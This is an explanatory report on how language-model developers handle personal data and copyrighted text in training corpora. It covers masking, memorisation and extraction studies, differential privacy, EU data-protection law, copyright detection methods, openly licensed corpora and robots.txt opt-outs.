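The result partly supports masking, because halving the number of addresses cut extraction by four-fifths. A filter that removes most addresses should therefore also make the ones it misses harder to extract.

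Removing only a few addresses can lead a model to reveal others. The team deleted every address that a model had revealed, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. After four rounds, the prompts revealed no more addresses, though other prompts might still have worked. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained on unchanged text revealed fewer new ones, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses were already more predictable to the original model than those that never surfaced, which suggests that it had almost memorised them.

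### Why the effect occurs

Borkar and colleagues also tested a model after each tenth of its training. Up to a third of the memorisation was what they call "assisted", meaning that the model was trained on an address, did not output it at the next test, and output it only after training on other text.

The likely cause is shared n-grams, since many addresses contain the same first names, surnames and company domains. When later text repeats some of these pieces, the model assigns them a higher probability, and a partly learned address can become extractable. To test this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had become extractable only later in training, removed text containing the names in those addresses from the later training data, and retrained the model. Only ten of the addresses were then extractable.

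Some of these addresses would probably have stayed hidden after any change to the data. When the team replaced the later text with a fresh selection, four such addresses became extractable in only 36% of trials on average, which suggests that 64% would have stayed hidden anyway. But deleting the overlapping text hid 94% of the addresses. A simple classifier also predicted which of several addresses with the same first name would surface, with 94% precision and 87% recall, relying mostly on pairs of tokens that the address shared with recent training text.

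This mechanism suggests a weakness in masking addresses but not names, as the Apertus team did. If the masking misses an address, nearby names may help the model to memorise that address.

The effects also appeared with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and a second dataset of legal text, but we can't assume they would be the same size in pretraining. Nearly every passage in the experiment contained an address, whereas most web pages contain none. A pretraining corpus is also much larger, so a model has more time to forget an address it saw once. But a contact address may appear on hundreds of web pages, which gives the model many more chances to memorise it.

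Borkar and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model reveal personal information from its pretraining data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, because the addresses they tracked entered the models during fine-tuning. Their results still give developers a reason to repeat extraction tests after each stage of training, since an assistant may reveal an address that its base model did not.

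### What masking leaves in place

Counting correctly masked items can overstate how well a person is protected. If a program masks three of the four mentions of a person's name in a document, its recall is 75%, but a reader still learns the name. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) therefore counts a name as protected only if the program masks every mention. It reports a separate score for details that identify someone only in combination, such as a job and a home town.

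A stricter test is to try to identify people from the masked text. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) assumes an attacker who already knows something harmless about a person, such as a routine social activity, and uses it to find the person's record and infer something sensitive, such as their age or history of drug use. By this measure, Microsoft's commercial Azure masking tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The patients in such questions are usually invented and described in unusual detail, so the figure for ordinary web pages could be quite different.

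This attack requires access to the masked text, so it is a direct concern for published corpora such as Dolma and FineWeb, which anyone can search. If the corpus is secret, an outsider has to extract the passage from the model first.

Most developers also leave names in the corpus, along with whatever the web contains about each person. Masking names would protect private individuals, but it would also remove much of the information a model learns about politicians, scientists and writers. Masking would not prevent false statements either, because a model can generate a false accusation that appears nowhere in its corpus and attach it to a name the user supplies.

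Masking also doesn't stop a model from guessing personal details. Someone can paste in a stranger's anonymous posts and ask a model where the writer lives or how old they are. The model can answer from general knowledge of dialects, schools and prices, which a privacy filter would not remove. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list such inferences among the risks of scraping. They add that a model connected to a web search tool might unmask people who meant to write anonymously, and that fear of this could lead people to censor themselves.

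### Differential privacy

Instead of looking for personal information, a developer can limit how much any one piece of text affects the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in a single unit of text, and for any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

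The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether that unit was in the corpus. The guarantee covers every kind of content, including details that no detector would recognise.

Developers can hide the contribution of any single training example by capping how far each example can adjust the model's parameters and adding random noise to the total adjustment.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained this way from the start. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including a sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose a model trained without a certain page has a one-in-a-million chance of correctly completing someone's phone number. If the number appears in only one sequence, training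 with that page keeps the chance below eight in a million.

The guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If a phone number appears in k sequences, the factor becomes e^(kε), and δ also grows. With ε = 2, the factor is about 55 for two sequences and 22,000 for five. For seven it is 1.2 million, and the bound no longer rules out anything in the phone number example. This is a limit on the worst case, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. But differential privacy still offers little assurance for a home address copied across dozens of websites. The training procedure can't use the corpus alone to distinguish such an address from a widely reported fact that the model should learn.

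VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, although they sampled each document from most sources fewer than three times, and they counted every copy as a separate unit. They also split long documents across several sequences. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't protect a whole document as strongly as a single sequence, let alone everything about one person.

To check for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. None of its outputs matched the original exactly or differed from it by 10% or less, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. However, this test could miss a short item such as a phone number if the model reproduced it correctly but changed enough of the words around it.

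The privacy came at a considerable cost in ability:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

According to its developers, VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between the two models. The loss was greatest on trivia, probably because many such facts appear in only a few documents, and a private model can't rely much on any single document.

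Training also took a lot of compute. Noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples, so each step used about 518,000 sequences. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four times the size of the corpus. For a much larger model, this would add to an already enormous amount of compute. Even with differential privacy, Google's team first removed certain personal information from the corpus, as they had for Gemma 2.

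### What European law asks of scraped text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and it makes no general exception for public web pages. The EDPB, the joint board of Europe's national data protection authorities, has given the most detailed account of how the GDPR applies to training data. Its scraping guidelines are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

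A developer first needs a legal basis for using the data. Consent is rarely practical, because the developer has no contact with the people whose details it collects. Private companies therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, a company must have a lawful and specific interest and must need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

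Filtering counts towards the second and third conditions and is part of a separate duty to collect no more personal data than necessary. In the draft, the EDPB expects developers to exclude sites that are full of sensitive details and to use regular expressions to remove items with a recognisable format, such as social security numbers and telephone numbers. The Apertus filters cover neither type of number. The draft sets no minimum recall for such filters, so a developer can't tell from it how many missed items are acceptable.

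Further safeguards can change the result at the third condition, the balancing test. They include replacing names with placeholders, letting people object before collection starts, and removing duplicates to reduce memorisation. But measures the law already requires do not count as further safeguards, which makes the status of masking somewhat uncertain. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists masking and fake replacement details as possible further safeguards, and describes them as well suited to language models because training rarely depends on the actual details. The later draft, however, lists basic pattern filters among a developer's ordinary duties.

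Two examples in the draft show how the test might work. A company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no protective measures fails. A company that builds a text model will generally pass if it uses only freely accessible pages that people knowingly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, names its sources and helps people to exercise their rights. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, takes this to mean that filtering and similar safeguards make a developer significantly more likely to pass. But a developer using an ordinary web crawl would find it hard to match the second example, because many pages contain details about people that someone else posted.

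### Health, politics and other special categories

The GDPR prohibits using data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other matters unless a specific exception applies. A web corpus inevitably contains a great deal of this data, much of which pattern filters cannot detect.

The EDPB looks for a way around the problem in *GC and Others*, a case about search engines. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition applies to search engines too, but only within their operators' "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". So an operator doesn't have to check every page in advance, but must examine a result when the person concerned asks.

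The authorities think similar reasoning could cover a developer that collects sensitive data despite serious efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to filter before collection, delete sensitive data on discovery, test the model's resistance to extraction, and monitor its output after release. They stress that this isn't a general exemption and that each developer must show that its work resembles a search engine's. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a developer can't easily remove one fact from a model the way a search engine can remove one link without affecting the others.

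### When a corpus or model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but masking a corpus rarely makes it anonymous. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (Iceland's Data Protection Authority, 2026) explains that data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual from it. Xin's attack exploits much the same weaknesses.

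Whether masked data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying people. New EDPB guidelines on anonymisation take account of this ruling, according to Malta's IDPC (2026) in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*. A developer would find it hard to rely on the judgment for masked web pages, because anyone who finds the original page online can often restore the missing details.

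A model needs a separate assessment. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, a model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, whether someone attacks the model directly or just asks it questions. A model does not qualify simply because it consists of numbers. Authorities should consider how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used a technique such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks. None of these is conclusive alone, and a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

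Anonymity is harder to establish for open models than for internal ones, because an unknown number of people can attack an open model by unknown methods. If fine-tuning can also expose a previously hidden address, as Borkar found, a developer who releases a model for others to adapt can't fully establish its anonymity by testing only the released version.

### What happens to an erasure request

People can ask a company to erase their personal data if the company has used it unlawfully, and in some other circumstances. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. Before training, the developer only has to find and delete the text.

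Masking can make that search harder, because once a marker has replaced someone's email address, the developer can't use the address to find other details about them on the same page. The GDPR doesn't require companies to keep identifying data just to handle such requests. A developer who can't tell which passages concern a person may not have to act until the person supplies more information.

The EDPB concedes that developers can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. They can remove the text from the corpus, so that the next model doesn't learn from it, and add a filter that blocks the information in the current model's output. If sensitive data such as health details appear in the output, the authorities expect the developer to block them immediately. They want developers to consider unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a trained model, as a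 longer-term remedy once the methods are good enough. An output filter leaves the information in the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model without the data. The cost makes developers unlikely to do this for each request, but they could handle many requests together when they train a new version. Even then, Borkar's deletion experiments suggest that erasing one person's address may expose someone else's.

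The EDPB says authorities can respond to unlawful training with fines or by ordering the developer to delete part of the corpus or, where that isn't possible, the whole corpus or the model itself. Any such order has to be proportionate, so an authority would weigh the harm to people against the cost and consider whether retraining would be enough. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training can also affect other companies that deploy it, because they are supposed to check whether its developer broke the law.

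Lawyers writing in Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcome the draft's admission that models can't easily unlearn data, but object that its requirements don't always reflect this. In practice, a person's request can remove their data if it is made before training, but afterwards it will usually lead only to a filter.

### Proposed changes to the law

The EU is considering whether to write the legal basis for AI training into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital rules (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

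Under the EU member states' version of the Digital Omnibus, a new article would state that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states also decided to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and to add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes or placeholders. Those standards could eventually clarify how well developers must mask a corpus.

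The Austrian privacy group noyb argues that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". Other campaigners call it a blanket permission, and the political groups in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states, so the text could still change considerably. Until a new law takes effect, developers must justify their use of scraped personal data under the existing rules.

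## How can copyrighted text be recognised?

Developers infer whether a text is under copyright from where it came from, what licence accompanies it, or whether it matches a known work, because no program can determine this from the words alone. Each clue is often misleading, and few developers have measured the error rates. Some avoid the problem by building a corpus only from text they have permission to use, which leaves out most of the web.

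### Why the words don't reveal it

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes down an original text, without registration or a notice. Before building a family of Polish language models, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025, *PLLuM*) analysed Polish copyright law, which protects any individual creative work whatever its value or purpose. A restaurant review can qualify as well as a novel. Standard forms usually don't, because their writers make no creative choices, but the team concedes that protected and unprotected texts are hard to tell apart in a large, mixed corpus.

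If a page carries no licence, its owner keeps all rights, so a developer can't treat missing information as permission.

Whether a text is copyrighted also depends on the country. Reports by US federal employees are free of copyright from the start, while the British government keeps copyright in many of its own reports. In Europe, protection usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a program would need the author's name and date of death. Permission can also be limited to certain uses. Polish universities may copy fragments of protected works for research, but not to train a model for public release. The law doesn't define a fragment, and Kocoń and colleagues note that either 10% or 90% of a work might count.

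### Rules based on the source

The simplest way to recognise copyrighted text is to check its source against a blocklist of sites that publish protected work. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an Italian language model. The list covers newspapers, broadcasters, book publishers, legal databases and scientific journals, including bbc.co.uk, penguin.co.uk and nature.com.

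A web address shows where a crawler found a text, not who owns it. If someone pastes a newspaper article into a blog, blocking the newspaper's site doesn't remove the copy. This kind of filter probably misses popular works most often, because more people copy them. It also removes text that anyone may reuse, such as the many openly licensed papers on nature.com.

Blocklists of pirate libraries can miss pirated books that have been repackaged in a dataset. Books3 contained 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Developers downloaded Books3 as a ready-made dataset, so a filter that checked web addresses would not have caught the books.

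### Rules based on the licence

Many websites use standard licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. CC BY lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author, and CC BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations under the same licence. Other versions forbid commercial use or adaptations. An owner who uses CC0 gives up all rights.

Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. Such a marker may apply only to one photograph in an otherwise unlicensed article, so the team manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the text. The automatic search therefore had a precision of about 54% by domain. Its precision by page may have been higher, because a rejected domain could still contain some openly licensed pages.

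The team didn't measure recall but gives reasons to expect many misses. Site owners often show the licence as an image, which a text search can't read. Others invent wording such as "MIT-ish terms", or write "All rights reserved" next to CC BY. *Common Corpus*, which presents a multilingual collection of two trillion tokens, describes similar trouble in three earlier projects that searched web archives for Creative Commons licences. Its developers left such pages out, and hope that a language model combined with a hand-picked list of domains will eventually do better.

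Licences are easier to detect in software, because programmers often put the full text of a standard licence in a separate file, which a program can compare with known licences. BigCode used licence detection to build The Stack, a collection of public code from GitHub. The collection grew from 6.4 terabytes in version 1 to 67.5 in version 2. Version 1.2 contains permissively licensed code and leaves out copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms. Version 2 also contains unlicensed code, so users who want only open code have to filter it again. Kandpal and colleagues kept code from a repository only if every licence detected there was open.

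Kandpal and colleagues applied the same test to discussions on GitHub, which inherit the licence of the code they concern. This reduced the number of repositories from 19 million to 10 million. They call the tools for code excellent and those for other text too unreliable in their announcement of the corpus, but give no error rate for either. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whether the person who added a licence wrote all the code.

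Developers use publication dates to tell whether old books are still in copyright. US copyright in older published works lasts 95 years from publication, so books published before 1931 are now out of copyright. When Kandpal's team collected its data in 2024, the cutoff was 1929, and the team used a library catalogue to find more than 130,000 books published before then.

For authors from outside the US, Common Corpus searched library records and Wikidata for dates of death. If it couldn't identify the author, or if a work had many authors, as newspapers do, it accepted only publications from before 1884, 140 years before 2024. The cutoff fails if an author lived for more than 70 years after publication. A book published in 1883 by a 20-year-old who died in 1955 would have stayed in copyright until the end of 2025.

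The makers applied these rules only where they couldn't rely on a library's assurance. One of their newspaper collections runs from 1618 to 1990, far beyond any of the cut-offs, so they presumably relied on the libraries' judgement for its newer articles.

### False licences

Licence laundering affects even well-known datasets. Books3 circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, although the books' copyright holders had granted no rights.

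Kandpal and colleagues call such false licences rampant on YouTube. They therefore hand-picked over 2,000 channels that publish original material, rather than trusting the CC BY label on individual videos, and transcribed 1.1 million videos from those channels. They also removed wikis that appeared to contain large amounts of other people's work, such as song lyrics, whatever their licence.

Licence labels on whole datasets are unreliable too. An audit of more than 1,800 text datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no licence file for 96.5% of 3,338 datasets.

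Jewitt and colleagues traced these labels through 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no licence, the model still had one in 88.8% of cases, so a user who checked only the model would see a licence with no established basis. The 10% of unlicensed datasets with the most such cases accounted for 89.5% of them.

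Licence restrictions also tended to disappear between dataset and application. In chains where the dataset, model and application all had a licence, permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, while every type of licence with stricter conditions survived in fewer than 7%. Jewitt and colleagues count each lost condition as laundering, which assumes that a dataset's licence binds the models trained on it, an open legal question. They could study only the 7.1% of models on the hosting site Hugging Face that declare their training data. Their figures cover the licence labels on datasets, models and applications, so they don't measure what share of the documents in a corpus has a false licence.

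### Matching against known works

A developer who has a copy of a protected work can search the corpus for it, wherever it appears and whatever licence it carries. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take these two sentences:

- The old lighthouse keeper climbed the stairs every night.
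- The old lighthouse keeper climbed the steps every night.

Each sentence has nine words and therefore seven 3-grams. They share four, from "the old lighthouse" to "keeper climbed the". The other three in each sentence contain "stairs" or "steps" and don't match. Four of the ten distinct 3-grams are shared, so J = 0.4, although only one word in nine has changed.

Comparing every pair of documents in this way would take too long, so developers, including FineWeb's, compare MinHash fingerprints. To make one fingerprint, a program gives each n-gram a random-looking number and keeps the smallest number from each document. Every n-gram in two documents' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number. The fingerprints match only if both documents contain that n-gram, so the chance of a match equals J.

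A copy of a longer text can still be recognised after a few edits, but not after many. The table uses FineWeb's settings to compare a 1,000-word text with a copy that has single words changed at well-spaced points. The calculation assumes that no 5-gram occurs twice in either text.

| Words changed | Jaccard similarity (5-grams) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 96% |
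| 50 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Changing one word in 20 is therefore usually enough to escape detection. Kocoń and colleagues set their threshold at J = 0.7 and write that this step deals with paraphrasing, among other things, but they report no test of that. Going by the table, it would catch light editing at most. A true paraphrase of the first example, such as "Each evening, the man who tended the beacon went up its steps", shares no 3-gram with the original, nor would a German translation.

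Paraphrases and translations matter because copyright also covers adaptations, so a translated novel can still belong to its original author. A developer could look for them by comparing embeddings instead of n-grams. But two journalists' independent reports of the same football match would also have similar embeddings, even though copyright protects only the way each journalist expresses the facts and not the facts themselves.

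Jaccard similarity also works badly for excerpts. A 5,000-word chapter has a similarity of only about 0.05 to the 100,000-word novel it comes from. Containment, the share of the chapter's n-grams that occur in the novel, is a better measure here and would be 100%. Longer n-grams make accidental matches rarer, but each changed word then breaks more of them. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams. Changing five well-spaced words in a 1,000-word copy would bring it just below that limit.

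The main obstacle is that matching requires a reference copy. A developer might obtain a large collection of published books, but nobody has a complete collection of protected web pages to compare against. A match also doesn't show whether the owner has allowed the use, or whether the copied passage is a short, lawful quotation. Kandpal and Kocoń and their colleagues used matching only to remove duplicates, not to find protected works.

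### A score that combines several clues

Ciarfaglia and colleagues combined several weak clues into one score for EngGPT2. They applied the filter to existing collections, including FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2. The score rises if a document has any of these features:

- an address on the blocklist
- signs of a book or article, such as chapter headings, a preface or page numbers
- legal wording, such as the © symbol, "All rights reserved" or a licence statement
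- an ISBN or a DOI, the standard identifiers for books and scholarly papers

About 24% of the documents had at least one such feature. Documents from news sites made up 7.9% of the corpus, those from broadcasters 6.3%, those with ISBNs 5.9% and those with legal wording 5.2%, with some overlap. A score threshold of 0.3 removed 18.8% of the corpus, and one of 0.4 removed 5.9%. The team doesn't state which threshold it used for the final model, or how much each feature adds to the score.

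The description also doesn't make clear how the blocklist works. In one place, the team writes that it removed every page from a listed domain, but news sites alone made up more of the corpus than the 5.9% that the whole filter removed at a threshold of 0.4. Either many news pages stayed in at that setting, or the 5.9% doesn't include pages already removed by address.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues call the 0.4 threshold more precise, but they don't report precision or recall for either threshold, or any test on republished copies. No one appears to have published precision or recall for any copyright filter on a web corpus.

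The filter could flag text that anyone may reuse, since a Victorian novel has chapter headings, an openly licensed textbook can have an ISBN, and a Creative Commons notice is a licence statement. It could also miss an ordinary blog post, which has none of these features but is just as protected as a newspaper article. The filter mainly detects professional publishing rather than copyright, which may be sensible because publishers are more likely than bloggers to object.

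The filter's recall for copyrighted documents must be low. If 90% of a web corpus is protected, a filter that removes 18.8% of the documents can catch at most 21% of the protected ones, even with no false positives. Removing 5.9% would catch less than 7% of them. The team therefore doesn't know the copyright status of most documents it labels "clean".

### Building a corpus from permitted text

A copyright filter keeps any document it can't identify as copyrighted, whereas a developer who starts from permitted text leaves such documents out. Starting from permitted text reduces the risk of including protected work, but it discards text whose owner would have been happy to share it.

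The Common Pile, the best-documented English example, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions and Wikipedia. Its makers followed the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, which requires that anyone be free to use, change and share a work for any purpose. CC BY, CC BY-SA and common software licences such as MIT meet this standard, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations don't. The team also excluded text written by language models trained on unlicensed work, because it's unclear who can license that text.

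Kandpal and colleagues accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. For open-access books, they required both a suitable licence in the catalogue and a recognised licence statement in the opening or closing pages. They rejected OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers, because it is known to give wrong licences. They also rejected YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts from videos labelled CC BY.

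Common Corpus includes both. OpenAlex supplies 192 billion tokens, nearly a tenth of the corpus. The corpus's makers searched OpenAlex for public-domain, CC BY and CC BY-SA papers and relied on the licences it listed. Kandpal and colleagues give no figure for how often those listings are wrong, so it doesn't follow that all of these papers are wrongly licensed.

Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, set a stricter standard. Under their protocol, a work qualifies if it was free of copyright when created, has since entered the public domain, or has a licence that lets users train and sell a model. They considered hundreds of sources and began with 16, which supplied 132 million documents.

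| | Common Pile | Common Corpus | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.6 TB | 7.4 TB | 3 TB |
| Languages | mainly English | nine with at least 10 billion tokens each | mainly English |
| Typical content | code, patents, research papers | old newspapers and books, official records, code | US government and court documents |
| CC BY | accepted | accepted | only if crediting the owner is practical |
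| CC BY-SA, including Wikipedia | accepted | accepted | excluded |

Much of the difference in content comes from how Wikipedia is treated. Bommarito and colleagues argue that its CC BY-SA licence would force developers to release their models on the same terms. The licence also requires crediting the authors, and the Wikimedia Foundation told them that a general notice to customers wouldn't be enough. Kandpal and colleagues accept the licence because it meets the Open Definition, though they concede that tracing a model's output to particular authors is still a research problem.

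The projects disagree even about the copyright status of identical documents. Common Corpus describes the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as public domain. Bommarito and colleagues treat filings with the regulator as copyrighted, but consider them usable because securities law and the filing system's terms give the public enough rights. Both include the reports, so the disagreement makes no practical difference here, but it would if a court rejected one of the two arguments.

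Developers can also buy permission. Kocoń and colleagues worked with publishers to obtain more Polish text, and expect most such licences to be limited in time and scope. A developer then has to track when each licence expires and what it allows.

None of these methods guarantees a clean corpus. Kandpal and colleagues warn that they may have missed some false licences, that owners may have changed their terms since late 2024, and that a free government report can quote a protected book. Bommarito and colleagues claim that even a cursory look at Common Corpus reveals a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted text, but they don't count it. They also complained that its makers hadn't explained how they verified copyright, and two months later the makers published their rules for cultural works.

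None of the three teams gives an error rate for its finished corpus. They could estimate one by drawing a random sample of documents and tracing the owner of each by hand. If none of 300 documents were wrongly included, the share in the whole corpus would probably be below 1%. In a corpus the size of Common Corpus, that could be up to 20 billion tokens of text that its makers had no permission to use.

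## How do opt-outs work, and are they honoured?

A developer who follows opt-outs doesn't have to work out whether copyright covers a page, because the website's owner has already refused. Owners usually refuse through robots.txt. Studies suggest that the large AI companies' training crawlers mostly follow the file, but many other bots don't. Most refusals apply only to future crawls, so pages that a company or an archive collected earlier can still end up in a corpus.

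### How robots.txt works

A site keeps the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. This file refuses OpenAI's training crawler but allows the one that supplies ChatGPT's search results:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

In a `robots.txt` file, the rule `Disallow: /` applies to every page on the site. A crawler follows only the group of rules that names it. If no group does, it follows the group for `*`, which covers all other crawlers. When two rules in a group match the same page, the longer one applies. A site owner who disallows GPTBot could therefore exempt press releases by adding `Allow: /press/` to its group.

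OpenAI has a third bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question requires it. Anthropic divides its bots in the same way. Search Engine Journal reports that blocking either company's training bot doesn't block its other two. Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, but OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

### What the file can't do

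A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler, which can download the file, ignore it and fetch every page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the current rules for these files in 2022 and states in them that they are not a form of access control. A crawler also chooses the name it gives to the server, and some bots try to hide what they are doing (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*).

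Site owners can enforce an opt-out by having their server refuse to deliver pages to bots. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this against bots that fetch pages for users, because most of them ignore robots.txt. But Fox warns that a setting for blocking AI training crawlers from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, also stops Google's and Microsoft's crawlers from indexing the site for search. Anthropic advises owners not to block its bots' IP addresses, because the bots then can't read the opt-out in robots.txt.

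A robots.txt file also applies to a site, not a work, so it misses republished copies, as a blocklist of web addresses does. A novelist can use the file on her own website to refuse training, but the shops and fan forums that carry her text have their own files. A site's owner can also allow training that its writers would refuse. A draft IETF standard acknowledges part of the problem, stating that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

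Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt. But many of the artists didn't know how to use these tools, or couldn't edit their site's robots.txt file because a hosting company ran the site.

### How many sites refuse, and which crawlers comply

Opt-outs increased quickly after AI companies published the names of their crawlers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked the robots.txt files of 14,000 domains that had supplied major corpora. Within a year, new restrictions had fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources.

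Ordinary sites were slower to act. Cloudflare reported that in mid-2025 only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had a robots.txt file. Of those files, 7.8% blocked GPTBot, or about 290 of the 10,000 domains. Google-Extended, Google's name for its AI controls, appeared in 5.6%, and ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, in under 5%. Cloudflare takes the gap between GPTBot and the other two as a sign that some owners wanted to refuse AI training in general but had listed only the best-known crawler.

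Liu and colleagues also tested crawlers and found that most of those run by large companies respected robots.txt, while most bots that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They changed the robots.txt rules in a series of experiments and used their university's web logs to track how 130 bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. All 130 bots identified themselves, so they may well have behaved better than anonymous ones.

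TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that went against a site's robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem. Its figure also includes bots that don't collect text for training, so it doesn't measure how much opted-out text ended up in training corpora.

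More recently, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that bots from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' sites, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That small share still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or close to 1,000 checks per site per day. This is more than enough, because the IETF standard lets a crawler reuse a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours. The count doesn't show what the bots did after reading the file.

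### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would follow a single robots.txt entry that refuses AI training at every participating company. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification and submitted it to the IETF the same day. In the draft, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the owner writes an ordinary group but names a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go. The draft's example is:

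```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts the whole site out of training except the press kit, for which it states a preference in favour. The longest-match rule still applies.

Existing files don't count as refusals under the draft. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a group for `*` never matches the new name, and a file without the new group states no preference. Even an owner who has blocked all crawlers from the entire site would have to add the new lines to use the signal. Older rules that name particular crawlers still work separately.

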